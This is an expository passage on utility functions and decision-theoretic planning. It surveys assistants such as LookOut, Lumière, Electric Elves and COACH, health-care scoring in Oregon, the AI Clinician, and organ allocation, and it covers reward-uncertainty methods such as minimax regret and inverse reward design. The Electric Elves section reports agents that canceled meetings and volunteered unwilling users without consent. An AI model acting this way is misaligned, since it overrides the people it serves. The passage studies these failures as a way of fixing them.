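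Horvitz pointed out that the utilities depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating and the utility of an unwanted calendar drops from 0.4 to 0, the threshold for opening it rises from 0.8 to 0.89. If the user is in a hurry and the utility of going without help drops from 0.6 to 0.2, the threshold for asking falls from 0.4 to 0.22.

LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly. A threshold implies a judgment about utilities that the user may not have considered. If the program cannot ask the user, a threshold of 0.9 for acting implies that the loss from an unwanted action is nine times the gain from a wanted one. Someone who picked 0.9 because it sounded cautious might disagree with that ratio.

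Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, still presents this paper as the foundational framework for assistants that take the initiative. Its thresholds are easier to read than most utility functions because they show exactly what the program will do at each probability, but the probability comes from the classifier.

The designers first trained LookOut's classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If only a tenth of a user's messages were relevant, a classifier that still assumed half were would assign a probability of 0.85 to a message whose true probability of being relevant was about 0.39. With the utilities in the table, the program would then open the calendar when it should do nothing. LookOut kept learning from each user's email, which could reduce this error.

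### Lumière and the Office Assistant

LookOut followed an earlier Microsoft project to help people with software. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes a prototype for the Excel spreadsheet program. In its influence diagram, the user's goal and skill determine what help the user needs. That need affects the user's actions and the words of any question the user types. The program infers the need from these actions and words, and should choose the help with the highest expected utility for the user.

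To find out which actions were informative, the team gave people spreadsheet tasks and told them that an experimental help system would make suggestions. The suggestions came from experts in another room, who could see only the user's screen. The experts could often work out the user's goal, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes understood it only after being confused at first.

Bad advice distracted people. They examined it carefully even though they knew the system was experimental, and they often tried the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and gave more of the same advice. With practice, the experts offered advice less often and phrased it conditionally, beginning with "if you are trying to do x". These results suggest assigning a low utility to unwanted help and being careful about treating a user's compliance as evidence of what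 the user wanted.

"The Lumiere Project" gives no numerical utilities. Its Excel prototype estimated the probability that the user wanted help and offered it when that probability passed a threshold. The user could change the threshold with a control in the help window. In one example, someone searched through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused, and the program offered help. If the user ignored the help window, the window apologized briefly and disappeared. The team also experimented with setting the threshold by a cost-benefit analysis based on how users felt about alerts.

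In January 1997 Microsoft released the Office Assistant, which used some of this work.

| Feature | Excel prototype | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | About 40 | Up to thousands in each application |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns over time, such as searching menus and then pausing | A few recent, mostly single actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Analyzed separately from actions |
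| User's skill | Stored in a profile | Not considered |
| When inferred help appeared | On request, or when the probability passed the threshold | Only on request |
| Appearance | Ordinary windows | Animated character |

Many people remember being interrupted by the Office Assistant, whose best-known character was a talking paperclip. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the product left out the part of the prototype that decided when to interrupt, whether by probability or by expected utility. Its unprompted offers must therefore have come from some other mechanism, so users' complaints about them are not evidence for or against the prototype's utility model.

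This account comes from the researchers whose features Microsoft dropped, so they had some reason to emphasize the differences. They were not opposed to the animated character, though. *Lumiere Project*, a page on Horvitz's website, mentions that the team built animations of such a character early on.

### Electric Elves

An assistant that works for several people must also consider how its choices affect everyone else. In the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California, about ten members of a research group each had a software agent called Friday, which ran around the clock from June to December 2000. It could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) explains how the agents decided when to consult their users.

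The first version had no utility function. Each agent used its user's earlier answers to learn one set of rules for predicting what the user would do and another for deciding when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply, even if colleagues were already in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which the agent acted by itself, and four serious mistakes followed.

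| Mistake | What was in charge | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Canceled a meeting with the division director | Learned rule | Generalized too far from its examples |
| Canceled the group's weekly research meeting | Learned rule and time limit | Had to act when the user did not reply in time |
| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by 5 minutes each time | Learned rule | Ignored the nuisance to the other participants |
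| Volunteered a user who did not want to give a presentation | Learned rule and time limit | Generalized from a few examples, then ran out of time |

The team replaced the learned rules with an MDP and a hand-written reward function. For a meeting, the main terms were:

- a value for getting the user's own decision
- a cost for rescheduling, which depended on factors such as the number of people attending and became infinite at the fourth delay
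- a cost for keeping the other participants waiting
- a value for the meeting taking place, and an additional value if the user attended
- a cost for contacting the user, which was higher by mobile phone than by a message on the user's workstation

With these terms, the agent could no longer make fifty short delays, and one longer delay usually scored better than several short ones. The penalty for a wrong cancellation was large enough that the agent asked first. If the user didn't reply, the agent could delay the meeting to allow more time for an answer, instead of guessing after five minutes.

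Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of planning ahead. They estimated that users took on average five minutes to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device, and they assumed that the cost of waiting grew exponentially. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding without asking was worth 14.8, and asking but deciding alone if no answer came was worth 41.9. Asking and waiting indefinitely, as the first agents had done, was worth −277. When the user was away from the department, waiting indefinitely was worth about −60 million. That figure mostly reflects the assumption of exponential growth, but the ranking of the strategies explains why the first agents failed.

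The reward could still be hard to read. The team varied the cost of rescheduling and counted the states in which the agent would ask its user. The number rose and then fell as the cost increased. Suppose that a user has a 50% chance of being late, that an unannounced late arrival costs 10, and that asking costs 1 and always gets a correct answer. If rescheduling costs D, the agent's options have these expected costs:

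- Reschedule without asking: D
- Leave the meeting as it is: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- Ask, and reschedule only if the user will be late: 1 + 0.5D

The agent should reschedule without asking if the cost of rescheduling, D, is below 2, ask if D is between 2 and 8, and leave the meeting alone if D is higher. Raising D to make the agent consult its user more would therefore work only until D passed 8. Scerri and colleagues saw the same effect when they varied the cost of keeping coworkers waiting. Small changes to the values they used in practice made little difference to the policy, although it was much less stable in other ranges.

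Once the agents were in use, users could change the agents' behavior by adding constraints. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required them to ask in certain situations. Scerri and colleagues thought users were unlikely to be able to express such knowledge as rewards and probabilities. A constraint can also affect earlier choices, because the planner must avoid any state in which every action is forbidden.

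Over seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of these delays without consulting anyone. None of the four serious mistakes recurred under the MDP. The errors Scerri and colleagues report were typically small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. These results are encouraging, but the users worked in the research group that built the agents, and no controlled experiment compared the two versions.

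The reward also had no terms for privacy or social norms, which users cared about. Some users felt they had less privacy because the agents posted their locations on a web page. Others started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. *Electric Elves* (2008), the team's later review of the project's problems, includes privacy and social norms among the issues the team had not anticipated.

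### COACH

Friday could ask its user what to do, but some people who need help cannot reliably answer. COACH is a program that helps people with dementia wash their hands without a caregiver beside them. A camera over the sink tracks the person's hands and the towel, and a POMDP chooses whether to wait, give a spoken prompt, give a more detailed prompt, add a video demonstration or call the caregiver. Khan and colleagues generated explanations for a handwashing planner of this kind. The program estimates how responsive the person is and how severe the dementia is from the person's behavior, because it cannot observe either directly.

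Whether an assistant should prompt the person first or call a caregiver immediately depends on the cost of each and the probability that a prompt works. Suppose that a prompt costs 1, and that a caregiver's visit costs 5 and always works. If the person follows a prompt with probability r, prompting first and calling the caregiver only if that fails has an expected cost of 1 + 5(1 − r). This is lower than the cost of calling immediately if r is above 0.2.

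*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) describes a test with six people but does not give the program's reward function. One person completed a step after 60% of the correct prompts she received, another after 43%, and the only participant with severe dementia after 5 of 73 (7%). Under the invented costs, the program should prompt the first two and call a caregiver immediately for the third. In practice, COACH usually tried a spoken prompt, then a video, and then called the caregiver.

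Each person washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, alternating between two-week periods with and without COACH. With COACH, the five people with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.9 of the 5 steps without a caregiver's help, up from 4.4. Their interactions with a caregiver fell about 60%, from 1.7 to roughly 0.65 per wash. Two of the five had already needed almost no help, and two others accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The fifth ignored COACH's prompts to use soap but followed the same request from a person. Interactions did not fall for the participant with severe dementia.

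Part of the benefit may have come from giving participants more time before anyone stepped in. In the periods without COACH, the caregiver stayed beside the participant and helped as she normally would. With COACH, she watched from the hallway and usually came only when the program called her. Participants sometimes paused for a few seconds and then resumed washing, and Mihailidis and colleagues thought most caregivers would not have waited that long. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the extra time.

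COACH missed 18 of the 165 occasions when someone needed a prompt, but 152 of the 299 prompts it gave were unnecessary. The unnecessary prompts sometimes irritated or confused people, and one participant told the program to shut up. Of the 152, 107 were reminders to use soap, and 59 of those came after the person had finished all five handwashing steps, mostly while they were drying their hands.

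The researchers thought the policy was working properly and traced the late soap prompts to the program's beliefs. They had designed COACH to gradually lower its probability that the hands were clean, so that it could recover from wrongly concluding that the person was finished. When someone dried their hands slowly, the probability that the hands were dirty eventually rose high enough for COACH to prompt for soap again. Raising the cost of a prompt might have reduced these errors, but it would also have discouraged prompts that people needed. The team instead planned to have COACH stop its guidance and call the caregiver once it was sufficiently sure that the hands were clean and dry.

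## Checking health-care scores against the choices they produce

The researchers who tested COACH could see a wrong prompt as soon as the program gave it. Governments and hospitals also use explicit scores to rank treatments or patients, but people may notice a bad ranking only when they compare many results. The error can be in the stated objective or in the predictions it relies on, and each needs a different fix.

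### Oregon's first list

In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Later that year a seven-year-old boy who needed a bone marrow transplant died of leukemia. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) describes the plan that followed. The state would cover everyone below the poverty line and pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission of 11 volunteers would rank the treatments, and the legislature would decide how far down the list the state would pay.

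The Commission ranked pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as appendicitis and appendectomy. For its first list, in 1990, it gave each pair a rating:

rating = cost of treatment / (net benefit × years the benefit lasts).

Oregon ranked pairs of conditions and treatments by cost per unit of net benefit, with the lowest at the top. Net benefit is a patient's average quality of life with the treatment minus the average without it, where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health. Doctors estimated the probability of each outcome, and 1,001 Oregonians rated symptoms and disabilities in a telephone survey. Hadorn's *Oregon priority setting process* gives the standard argument for such a formula, taken from Weinstein and Stason, that ranking by cost per unit of benefit gets the most health out of a fixed budget.

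DiPrete and Coffman write in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that all the commissioners, physicians or not, found that the list conflicted with their own judgment. Cheap, effective treatments for minor conditions, such as crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking, ranked above costlier and less certain treatments for very serious ones. Hadorn gave four examples in a 1991 article, *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*.

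| Treatment | Net benefit | Years | Cost | Rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth capping | 0.08 | 4 | $38.10 | 117.6 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | 117.8 | 372 |
| Splints for jaw-joint pain | 0.16 | 5 | $98.51 | 122.2 | 376 |
| Appendectomy | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | 122.5 | 377 |

The money for one appendectomy would pay for about 150 tooth caps. Under the formula, each cap is worth 0.32 years of perfect health and the appendectomy is worth about 47 years. The 150 caps are therefore worth 48 years and rank slightly higher than the appendectomy.

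### Whether the method or the data failed

Hadorn blamed the method, because people feel a duty to rescue someone who is about to die and don't think that any number of capped teeth makes up for failing to do so. The formula adds benefits across patients as an additive utility function adds attributes, so enough small gains can outweigh a life. The physician David Eddy replied in the same journal that cost-effectiveness analysis had not failed. He blamed much of the trouble on Oregon's use of crude estimates for broadly defined services.

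The table partly supports both of them. If a cap had cost $2 more, it would have ranked below an appendectomy, and at ten times the price its rating would have been 1,176. Better data might therefore have corrected this ranking. But the formula puts any treatment near the top if it is cheap enough, so even with accurate prices, a minor treatment could rank above a life-saving one.

*Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the state's ranking with two sets of cost-effectiveness figures. The rank correlation was 0.99 with the state's own data and −0.08 with published economic analyses. The state had applied its formula faithfully, but to figures that bore almost no relation to the published ones. This is good evidence that the state's data were poor, although the published estimates may also have had errors.

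The quality-of-life weights were another weak point. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, part of a federal evaluation of the plan, prints the weights from the California scale that Oregon adapted. A single item covering earache, toothache, crooked teeth, a runny nose and trouble hearing lowers quality of life by 0.170. Missing, paralyzed or broken limbs lower it by 0.333. Before any limits on movement are counted, straightening two people's teeth therefore adds slightly more to the total score than restoring one person's limb.

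Oregon collected its own weights, using similar items and questions that were easier to answer than a standard gamble. Respondents rated each problem from 0 to 100, assuming it was permanent and their only one. The formula used these ratings to calculate how many cases of crooked teeth were as bad as one lost limb, but nobody asked respondents to make that comparison.

### The lists that replaced it

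The Commission dropped the formula. According to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991), the commissioners sorted the condition-treatment pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories before the individual pairs. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery ranked highest, maternity care second, and treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life last. To rank the categories, each commissioner weighted three attributes (value to society, value to a person who needs the service, and how essential it is to basic care) and scored every category from 1 to 10 on each. In the report's example, a commissioner might give infertility services 10 for value to the individual but 2 and 1 on the other attributes. Infertility services ranked fifteenth in the final order of categories.

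Within a category, the Commission ranked pairs by net benefit without dividing by cost. The commissioners then manually moved items that seemed out of place, considering cost and public health among other things. The final list had 709 items, and the legislature set the funding cutoff at number 587.

Tengs and colleagues found that the lists of 1991 to 1993 had almost no correlation with Oregon's own cost-effectiveness data. Their correlations with the published estimates were modest, at 0.39, 0.25 and 0.24. Even so, the commissioners' categories and hand adjustments came closer to those estimates than the formula designed to rank by cost-effectiveness.

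In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan, saying that the list undervalued the lives of people with disabilities. Bodenheimer calls this reason "somewhat questionable". DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan, write that the Commission had to remove the survey answers and could use only two objective factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. About 85% of the items kept nearly the same rank on the next list, so the survey weights probably had little influence on the list that the government rejected. The plan won approval in March 1993 and began in February 1994.

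The objection to the weights has persisted. In *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, a consumer advocate sent legislators the 1992 rejection letter to back a later bill that would ban such measures from the ranking.

The commissioners returned to a formula in 2006. It multiplies a category weight by the sum of several impact scores, by the treatment's effectiveness and by the share of patients who need it, and uses cost only to break ties. Maternity care has a category weight of 100, and conditions that clear up by themselves have a weight of 5. A maternity service with an impact of 3 out of 25 and an effectiveness of 3 out of 5 scores 900 if everyone needs it, while a condition that clears up by itself can score at most 5 × 25 × 5 = 625. A reader can therefore predict much of the order from the category weights, which also reflect the commissioners'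 judgment about what matters.

The list was a poorer guide to what patients received. In 1997, 87% of the people covered were in managed-care plans that received a fixed payment per member and could pay for treatments below the line. One plan approved a $75,000 transplant of unproven benefit for a nine-year-old. Some doctors also chose a diagnosis above the line for an illness below it. According to the Oregon Health Authority, the federal government now requires the state to phase out, by January 1, 2027, the waiver that allows it to use the list to limit coverage.

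### The AI Clinician

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids and, if blood pressure stays low, vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Doctors disagree about the best balance between the two. Komorowski and colleagues used an MDP to look for that balance in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018).

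*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* summarizes the design. The planner learned from the records of 17,083 patients in Boston, divided into four-hour blocks. It assigned each patient in each block to one of 750 states and suggested a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with no other rewards, so maximizing it was almost the same as maximizing survival. The two differed slightly because the discount factor of 0.99 per block made a death one day later count as −94 instead of −100.

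Like NJFun's reward, this one has no weights to get wrong, and most patients and doctors would accept survival as the main goal. Critics objected to the doses and to the evidence that they were better.

Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found that a policy learned from similar sepsis records recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the records included almost no very sick patients who had been left untreated, the algorithm estimated that withholding treatment might be better than the treatments known to end badly. This fault lies in the model, since changing the reward would not supply the missing records.

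Someone reading a reward for survival would not foresee that error, and not every such system makes it. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that clinicians gave neither treatment about 25% of the time, and that all the learned policies withheld both less often.

The main evidence for the AI Clinician was that patients died less often when their doctors' doses happened to match its advice. Those patients may have been less ill in ways that the 750 states did not capture, so the comparison can't support the inference in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* that such systems far exceed the experience of human clinicians.

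Komorowski and colleagues also estimated the policy's value by giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembled its advice, and they checked it on a second American database. Gottesman and colleagues warned that such estimates can depend on very few patients. If doctors chose the recommended doses half the time, independently in each block, only one patient in 4,096 would receive the recommended treatment throughout two days, or 12 blocks. The 17,083 patients would include about four such cases, and the fifth of the records set aside for validation would include fewer than one on average.

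Festor and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the Safety of AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, instead asked clinicians which decisions would be dangerous, and defined four hazards. The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous recommendations than doctors had for three of the hazards, with no significant difference for the fourth. They then changed the reward to discourage hazardous decisions and retrained the system, which became safer without a loss in its estimated performance. Jia and colleagues (2021) had made a similar change to a related system to prevent abrupt changes in the vasopressor dose.

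By penalizing abrupt changes, the designers made up for something the model had not learned, rather than for an attribute missing from the reward. These changes are dangerous mainly because they can kill, and the original reward already covered death. If the model had predicted their effect on survival correctly, the planner would have avoided them without a penalty. Such a penalty works for hazards that doctors can list in advance.

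Later tests have involved doctors more than patients. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations*, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses for patients drawn from 24 recorded cases. Seeing the AI Clinician's suggestion changed their prescriptions significantly, and adding a simple explanation had no further effect. No trial appears to have reported whether patients do better when their doctors see the AI's suggestions.

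### The US lung score

When a donor's lungs become available in the United States, a computer ranks the patients who could receive them. Until 2023 it first sorted patients into groups, starting with those who had the donor's exact blood type and were within 250 miles, and ranked them by medical score only within each group (*Identical versus compatible blood typing* describes the order). In March 2023 a single score replaced the groups. It has a maximum of 100 points:

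- 25 for the risk of dying without a transplant
- 25 for expected survival after one
- 25 for access, mostly for children
- 15 for biological disadvantages, divided equally among blood type, height and immune sensitivity
- 10 for the practicality of delivering the lungs

The organ network used two methods to find weights. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) fitted a points formula to the old system's rankings. These weights describe the old policy, whether or not anyone wants to keep it. The network also asked patients, professionals and the public to compare the goals in pairs, using the analytic hierarchy process, and its lung committee adjusted the results using simulations.

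The new score was meant to help patients whom the old rules disadvantaged, and early analyses suggest that it helped some of them, including those who need more than one organ (*Transplant Access, Waitlist Outcomes, and Survival Among Candidates With Lung-Liver Listing Intent*). But within months, the network's monitoring showed that patients with blood type O were receiving transplants at a lower rate than before.

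Lungs from a type O donor can go to a patient of any blood type, but a type O patient can receive only type O lungs. Suppose there are 100 donors, half type O and half type A, and the waiting list has the same mix. If type O lungs go to type O patients first, each group receives 50 transplants. If blood type earns no points and the two groups' other scores are similar, the type O lungs are split evenly, so type A patients receive 75 transplants and type O patients receive 25.

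The extra points for type O were supposed to prevent this, but a weight of 5 doesn't show whether they are enough, because it sets only the maximum. A separate scale determines how many of the 5 points each blood type receives. If the leading candidates usually differ by 2 points on everything else, a bonus of half a point will seldom change who gets the lungs, while a bonus of 5 usually will. People comparing "blood type" with "medical urgency" in pairs can't be expected to know this. Also, under the old rule, no medical score could outweigh an exact match within a group's distance, whereas a weighted sum always allows this.

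In September 2023 the network gave type O candidates more points. The fault was in the scoring function, since the biology was well known and the ranking followed the published points. Finding the fault in advance would have required predicting the score's effects across the whole mix of donors and patients.

### The UK liver score

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in Britain, began to offer livers from brain-dead donors to named patients across the country. Very urgent patients and some special groups come first. For most others, as *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes, a Transplant Benefit Score helps to direct each liver to the patient likely to benefit most:

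score = expected years alive in the next five with the transplant − expected years alive in the next five without it.

Two statistical models make the predictions from details of the patient and the donor. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in simulations, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life overall. The early results matched the simulations. Allen and colleagues' *Transplant Benefit-based Offering of Deceased Donor Livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after joining the list improved.

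Both terms of the score stop at five years, which matters most for people who could live much longer. In this invented example, each patient's lifespan is known exactly.

| Patient | Years without transplant | Years with transplant | Score | Full gain in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 2 | 40 | 3 | 38 |
| Aged 65 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 11 |

The liver goes to the older patient, although the younger one would gain more than three times as many years. The score's first term is the same for anyone likely to survive five years after a transplant, so the ranking depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without one. Older patients tend to die sooner.

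In *Effect of Recipient Age on Prioritisation for Liver Transplantation in the UK*, Attia and colleagues (2024) concluded that the scheme had shifted livers from younger to older patients, and that younger patients had to be sicker to reach the same priority. They also reported that death rates on the waiting list had become more equal across ages, which a defender of the scheme could reasonably count in its favor. The age effect comes from the objective, and the predictions behind it may be quite accurate. A reader who knew about the five-year limit could have foreseen the effect, but not from the words "transplant benefit" alone.

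*Implausible Algorithm Output in UK Liver Transplantation Allocation Scheme* (2023), by Attia and colleagues, reported a different problem with cancer. The score could predict that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise similar patient without cancer. This reduced the predicted benefit of a transplant and so lowered the cancer patient's priority. Selection may explain the prediction, since doctors put cancer patients on the waiting list only if their tumors are small and remove them if the tumors grow too much. Records of such patients would make cancer look less dangerous than it is, and no change to the objective would correct that. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes another benefit score, which uses a single model to compare patients with and without the most common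 liver cancer on one scale.

NHS Blood and Transplant has defended the scheme by pointing to its overall results and says it keeps the score under review. Extending the limit would help younger patients only if the new limit were long enough. With a ten-year limit, the patients in the example would score 8 and 9, and the liver would still go to the older one. The younger patient would rank first only with a limit above 13 years, and the models would then have to predict survival much further ahead for every patient on the list.

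## Planning when the utility function is known to be incomplete

Programs that allocate livers and lungs apply a published score until officials change it. Some researchers have instead built planners that treat a written utility function as partial evidence of what people want, and that choose cautiously or ask questions when that evidence is insufficient. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes assumes a robot that keeps optimizing one incomplete function, and these planners are partly an attempt to avoid the theorem's result by dropping that assumption.

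### Minimax regret

A designer who cannot give an exact reward may still be able to give a range. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2009, showed how to plan with ranges alone. The regret of a policy π under a reward function r is the value it loses by not being the best policy for r:

regret(π, r) = V_r(best policy for r) − V_r(π).

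A policy's maximum regret is its highest regret under any reward function within the ranges. The planner picks the policy with the lowest maximum regret, called the minimax-regret policy.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer knows only that the breakage penalty lies between 10 and 100. The short route scores 9 minus a tenth of the penalty, and the safe route scores 6.

| Route | Value if penalty is 10 | Value if penalty is 100 | Regret at 10 | Regret at 100 | Maximum regret |
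|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | −1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Safe | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The planner takes the safe route and loses at most 2 points, whatever the true penalty is. If it can randomize, taking the short route with probability 2/9 lowers its worst-case expected loss to about 1.6 points.

An older approach, maximin, picks the policy with the best worst-case value. Maximin and regret minimization differ if the range is 10 to 45. The short route's worst value is then 4.5, so a maximin planner still takes the safe route. A planner that minimizes regret takes the short route, because it can be at most 1.5 worse than the safe route, while the safe route can be 2 worse than the short one.

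To narrow the ranges, the planner asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is the penalty at least 55?", using the midpoint of the current range. Suppose the technician's true penalty is 20. He answers no, which leaves a range of 10 to 55, and the planner still chooses the safe route. He answers no again at 32.5, and the planner switches to the short route, with a maximum regret of 0.25. After a third no, at 21.25, the short route is certain to be the best. If his penalty were 60, his first answer would have shown that the safe route was best.

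When many rewards are unknown, the planner also has to decide which one to ask about. Regan and Boutilier compared two rules. The first picks the reward with the widest range of possible values. The second multiplies each range by how often the planner's current policy, or the rival policy that would make it look worst, is expected to receive that reward, and picks the largest product. Suppose the penalty for entering a distant workshop could be anything from 0 to 200, but neither policy goes there. Under the first rule, the planner asks about the workshop. Under the second, the workshop scores 0, while breakage, with a range of 90 and an expected frequency of 0.1, scores 9, so the planner asks about breakage.

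They tested the rules on 20 random MDPs, each with 50 unknown rewards. With the second rule, the planner needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a policy it could prove optimal, although the ranges still had 68% of their original total width. In a problem of dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 rewards, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which concerned only 12% of the rewards. A planner can therefore behave well while most of its reward function remains unknown, and someone reading the ranges would need to know which ones matter.

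A program answered all these questions using the true rewards, so the tests did not include elicitation errors. One wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers for later work. They suggested making the questions easier by turning them into standard gambles, but answers to standard gambles shift with the form of the question. They also note that people may rate a state highly because it leads to other good states, and the planner then counts the benefit twice.

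### Inverse reward design

Many designers write exact numbers and do not know which ones to doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer this from the setting in which the designer tested the reward. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behavior in that setting, as judged by the true reward. If w̃ stands for the written weights, M̃ for the test setting and w for a candidate set of true weights, Bayes' rule gives

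P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ is the average amount of each attribute the robot collects when it follows w̃ in the test setting, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every function the designer could have written, where φ holds the attributes that function would have produced. Dividing by Z(w) stops a candidate from gaining support merely because it scores all behavior highly.

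"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot whose designer expects it to meet only grass and dirt, and forgets about lava. In a small invented version, the test yard has two paths of equal length, one all dirt and the other crossing two squares of grass. The designer assigns −1 to grass and 0 to lava, and the robot takes the dirt path. The table compares three candidate utility functions, with β = 1. All three were equally likely beforehand, and the designer could have written any of them.

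| Candidate | Grass | Lava | Chance of writing −1 and 0 if this is true | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | −1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Lava is dangerous | −1 | −10 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Grass is desirable | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The test is evidence against the third candidate, because a designer who liked grass would probably have noticed the robot avoiding it. It doesn't distinguish between the other two, which lead to the same behavior in a yard without lava. A more reliable designer (a higher β) would make the third candidate even less likely but leave the other two equally likely.

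The robot then has to use this uncertainty. Suppose crossing one square of lava would save it six steps at 1 point each. The average lava weight is about −4.5, so a planner that maximizes expected reward crosses, for an expected gain of about 1.5 points. This planner discards the uncertainty, because averaging over the reward functions is the same as planning with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst candidate reward function. Crossing then loses 4 points, so the robot goes around.

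Inverse Reward Design describes a simulated world in which the reward was written for maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass, and robots were then run on new maps that were 5% lava. Robots using the paper's method entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and only 50 sensor readings that differed by terrain. The problem was much harder when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labeled lava as the target.

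This caution makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including "a giant pot of gold". Worst-case planning also depends on what counts as zero utility. If the designer measures every attribute relative to one action, that action scores 0 under every candidate utility function, and the robot will take it unless an alternative is better under all of them. The researchers compared several reference points in trial runs, and the average attributes from the test setting worked best. Predicting the robot's route therefore requires knowing the reference point as well as the weights.

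The method also depends on the designer having succeeded in the test setting, and some of Booth and colleagues' participants did not. The error model treats a designer's mistakes as random, but most of those participants chose their numbers in the same mistaken way. The method can also treat a harm that was already present during testing as approved. If the delivery robot's motors were loud in the test corridor and the designer did not notice, the method can infer that noise is acceptable.

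Two follow-ups loosen the requirements. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines them as separate evidence about the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) does not need the true reward to be a weighted sum, as long as a program can approximately update a prior.

### Asking before changing things

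The planner can also assume that anything the user has not mentioned should stay as it is. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The robot does not change the last group until the user gives permission.

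Their example is a robot that has to turn off a switch across a room containing a carpet, boxes and doors. The step counts here are invented, and the room is simplified.

| Route | Steps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | 5 | carpet |
| Through a door, moving a box | 7 | door, box |
| Through the door, around the box | 9 | door |
| The long way around | 15 | nothing |

Without permission, the robot takes 15 steps. Suppose it can interrupt the user once, to ask about two features. If it asks about the carpet and the door, the worst case is that the user would have allowed the door and the box but not the carpet. The robot then takes 9 steps when 7 were possible, so the maximum regret is 2. The maximum regret is 10 for asking about the door and the box, and 8 for the carpet and the box, so the robot asks about the carpet and the door.

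The robot never asks about a feature that no best plan would change, however the user answered, such as a door on the wrong side of the building. Finding the features that matter can require solving a separate planning problem for every combination of features, which means 1,024 problems for ten features. In the researchers' four-feature example, a pruning rule removed 11 of the 16 problems. If approximations lead the robot to ask a poor question, it may miss a shortcut, but it still changes nothing without permission.

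In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, choosing the question carefully helped most when the robot could ask about only a few of many relevant carpets. When it could ask about nearly all of them, random questions did about as well. The same team's later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers rooms where the robot knows of no permitted route at the start. The robot tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

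A user may prefer some side effects, such as a dirty carpet, to a very slow robot. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) gives the planner a second objective, a penalty for side effects that it learns from feedback after release. The planner puts its assigned task first and reduces side effects only within a set allowance for doing the task less well, called slack. If pushing a box over a rug takes 20 steps and going around takes 22, a slack of 2 steps is enough to protect the rug. The planner will use all of its slack even for a tiny reduction in side effects, so a generous allowance can make it much slower for little benefit.

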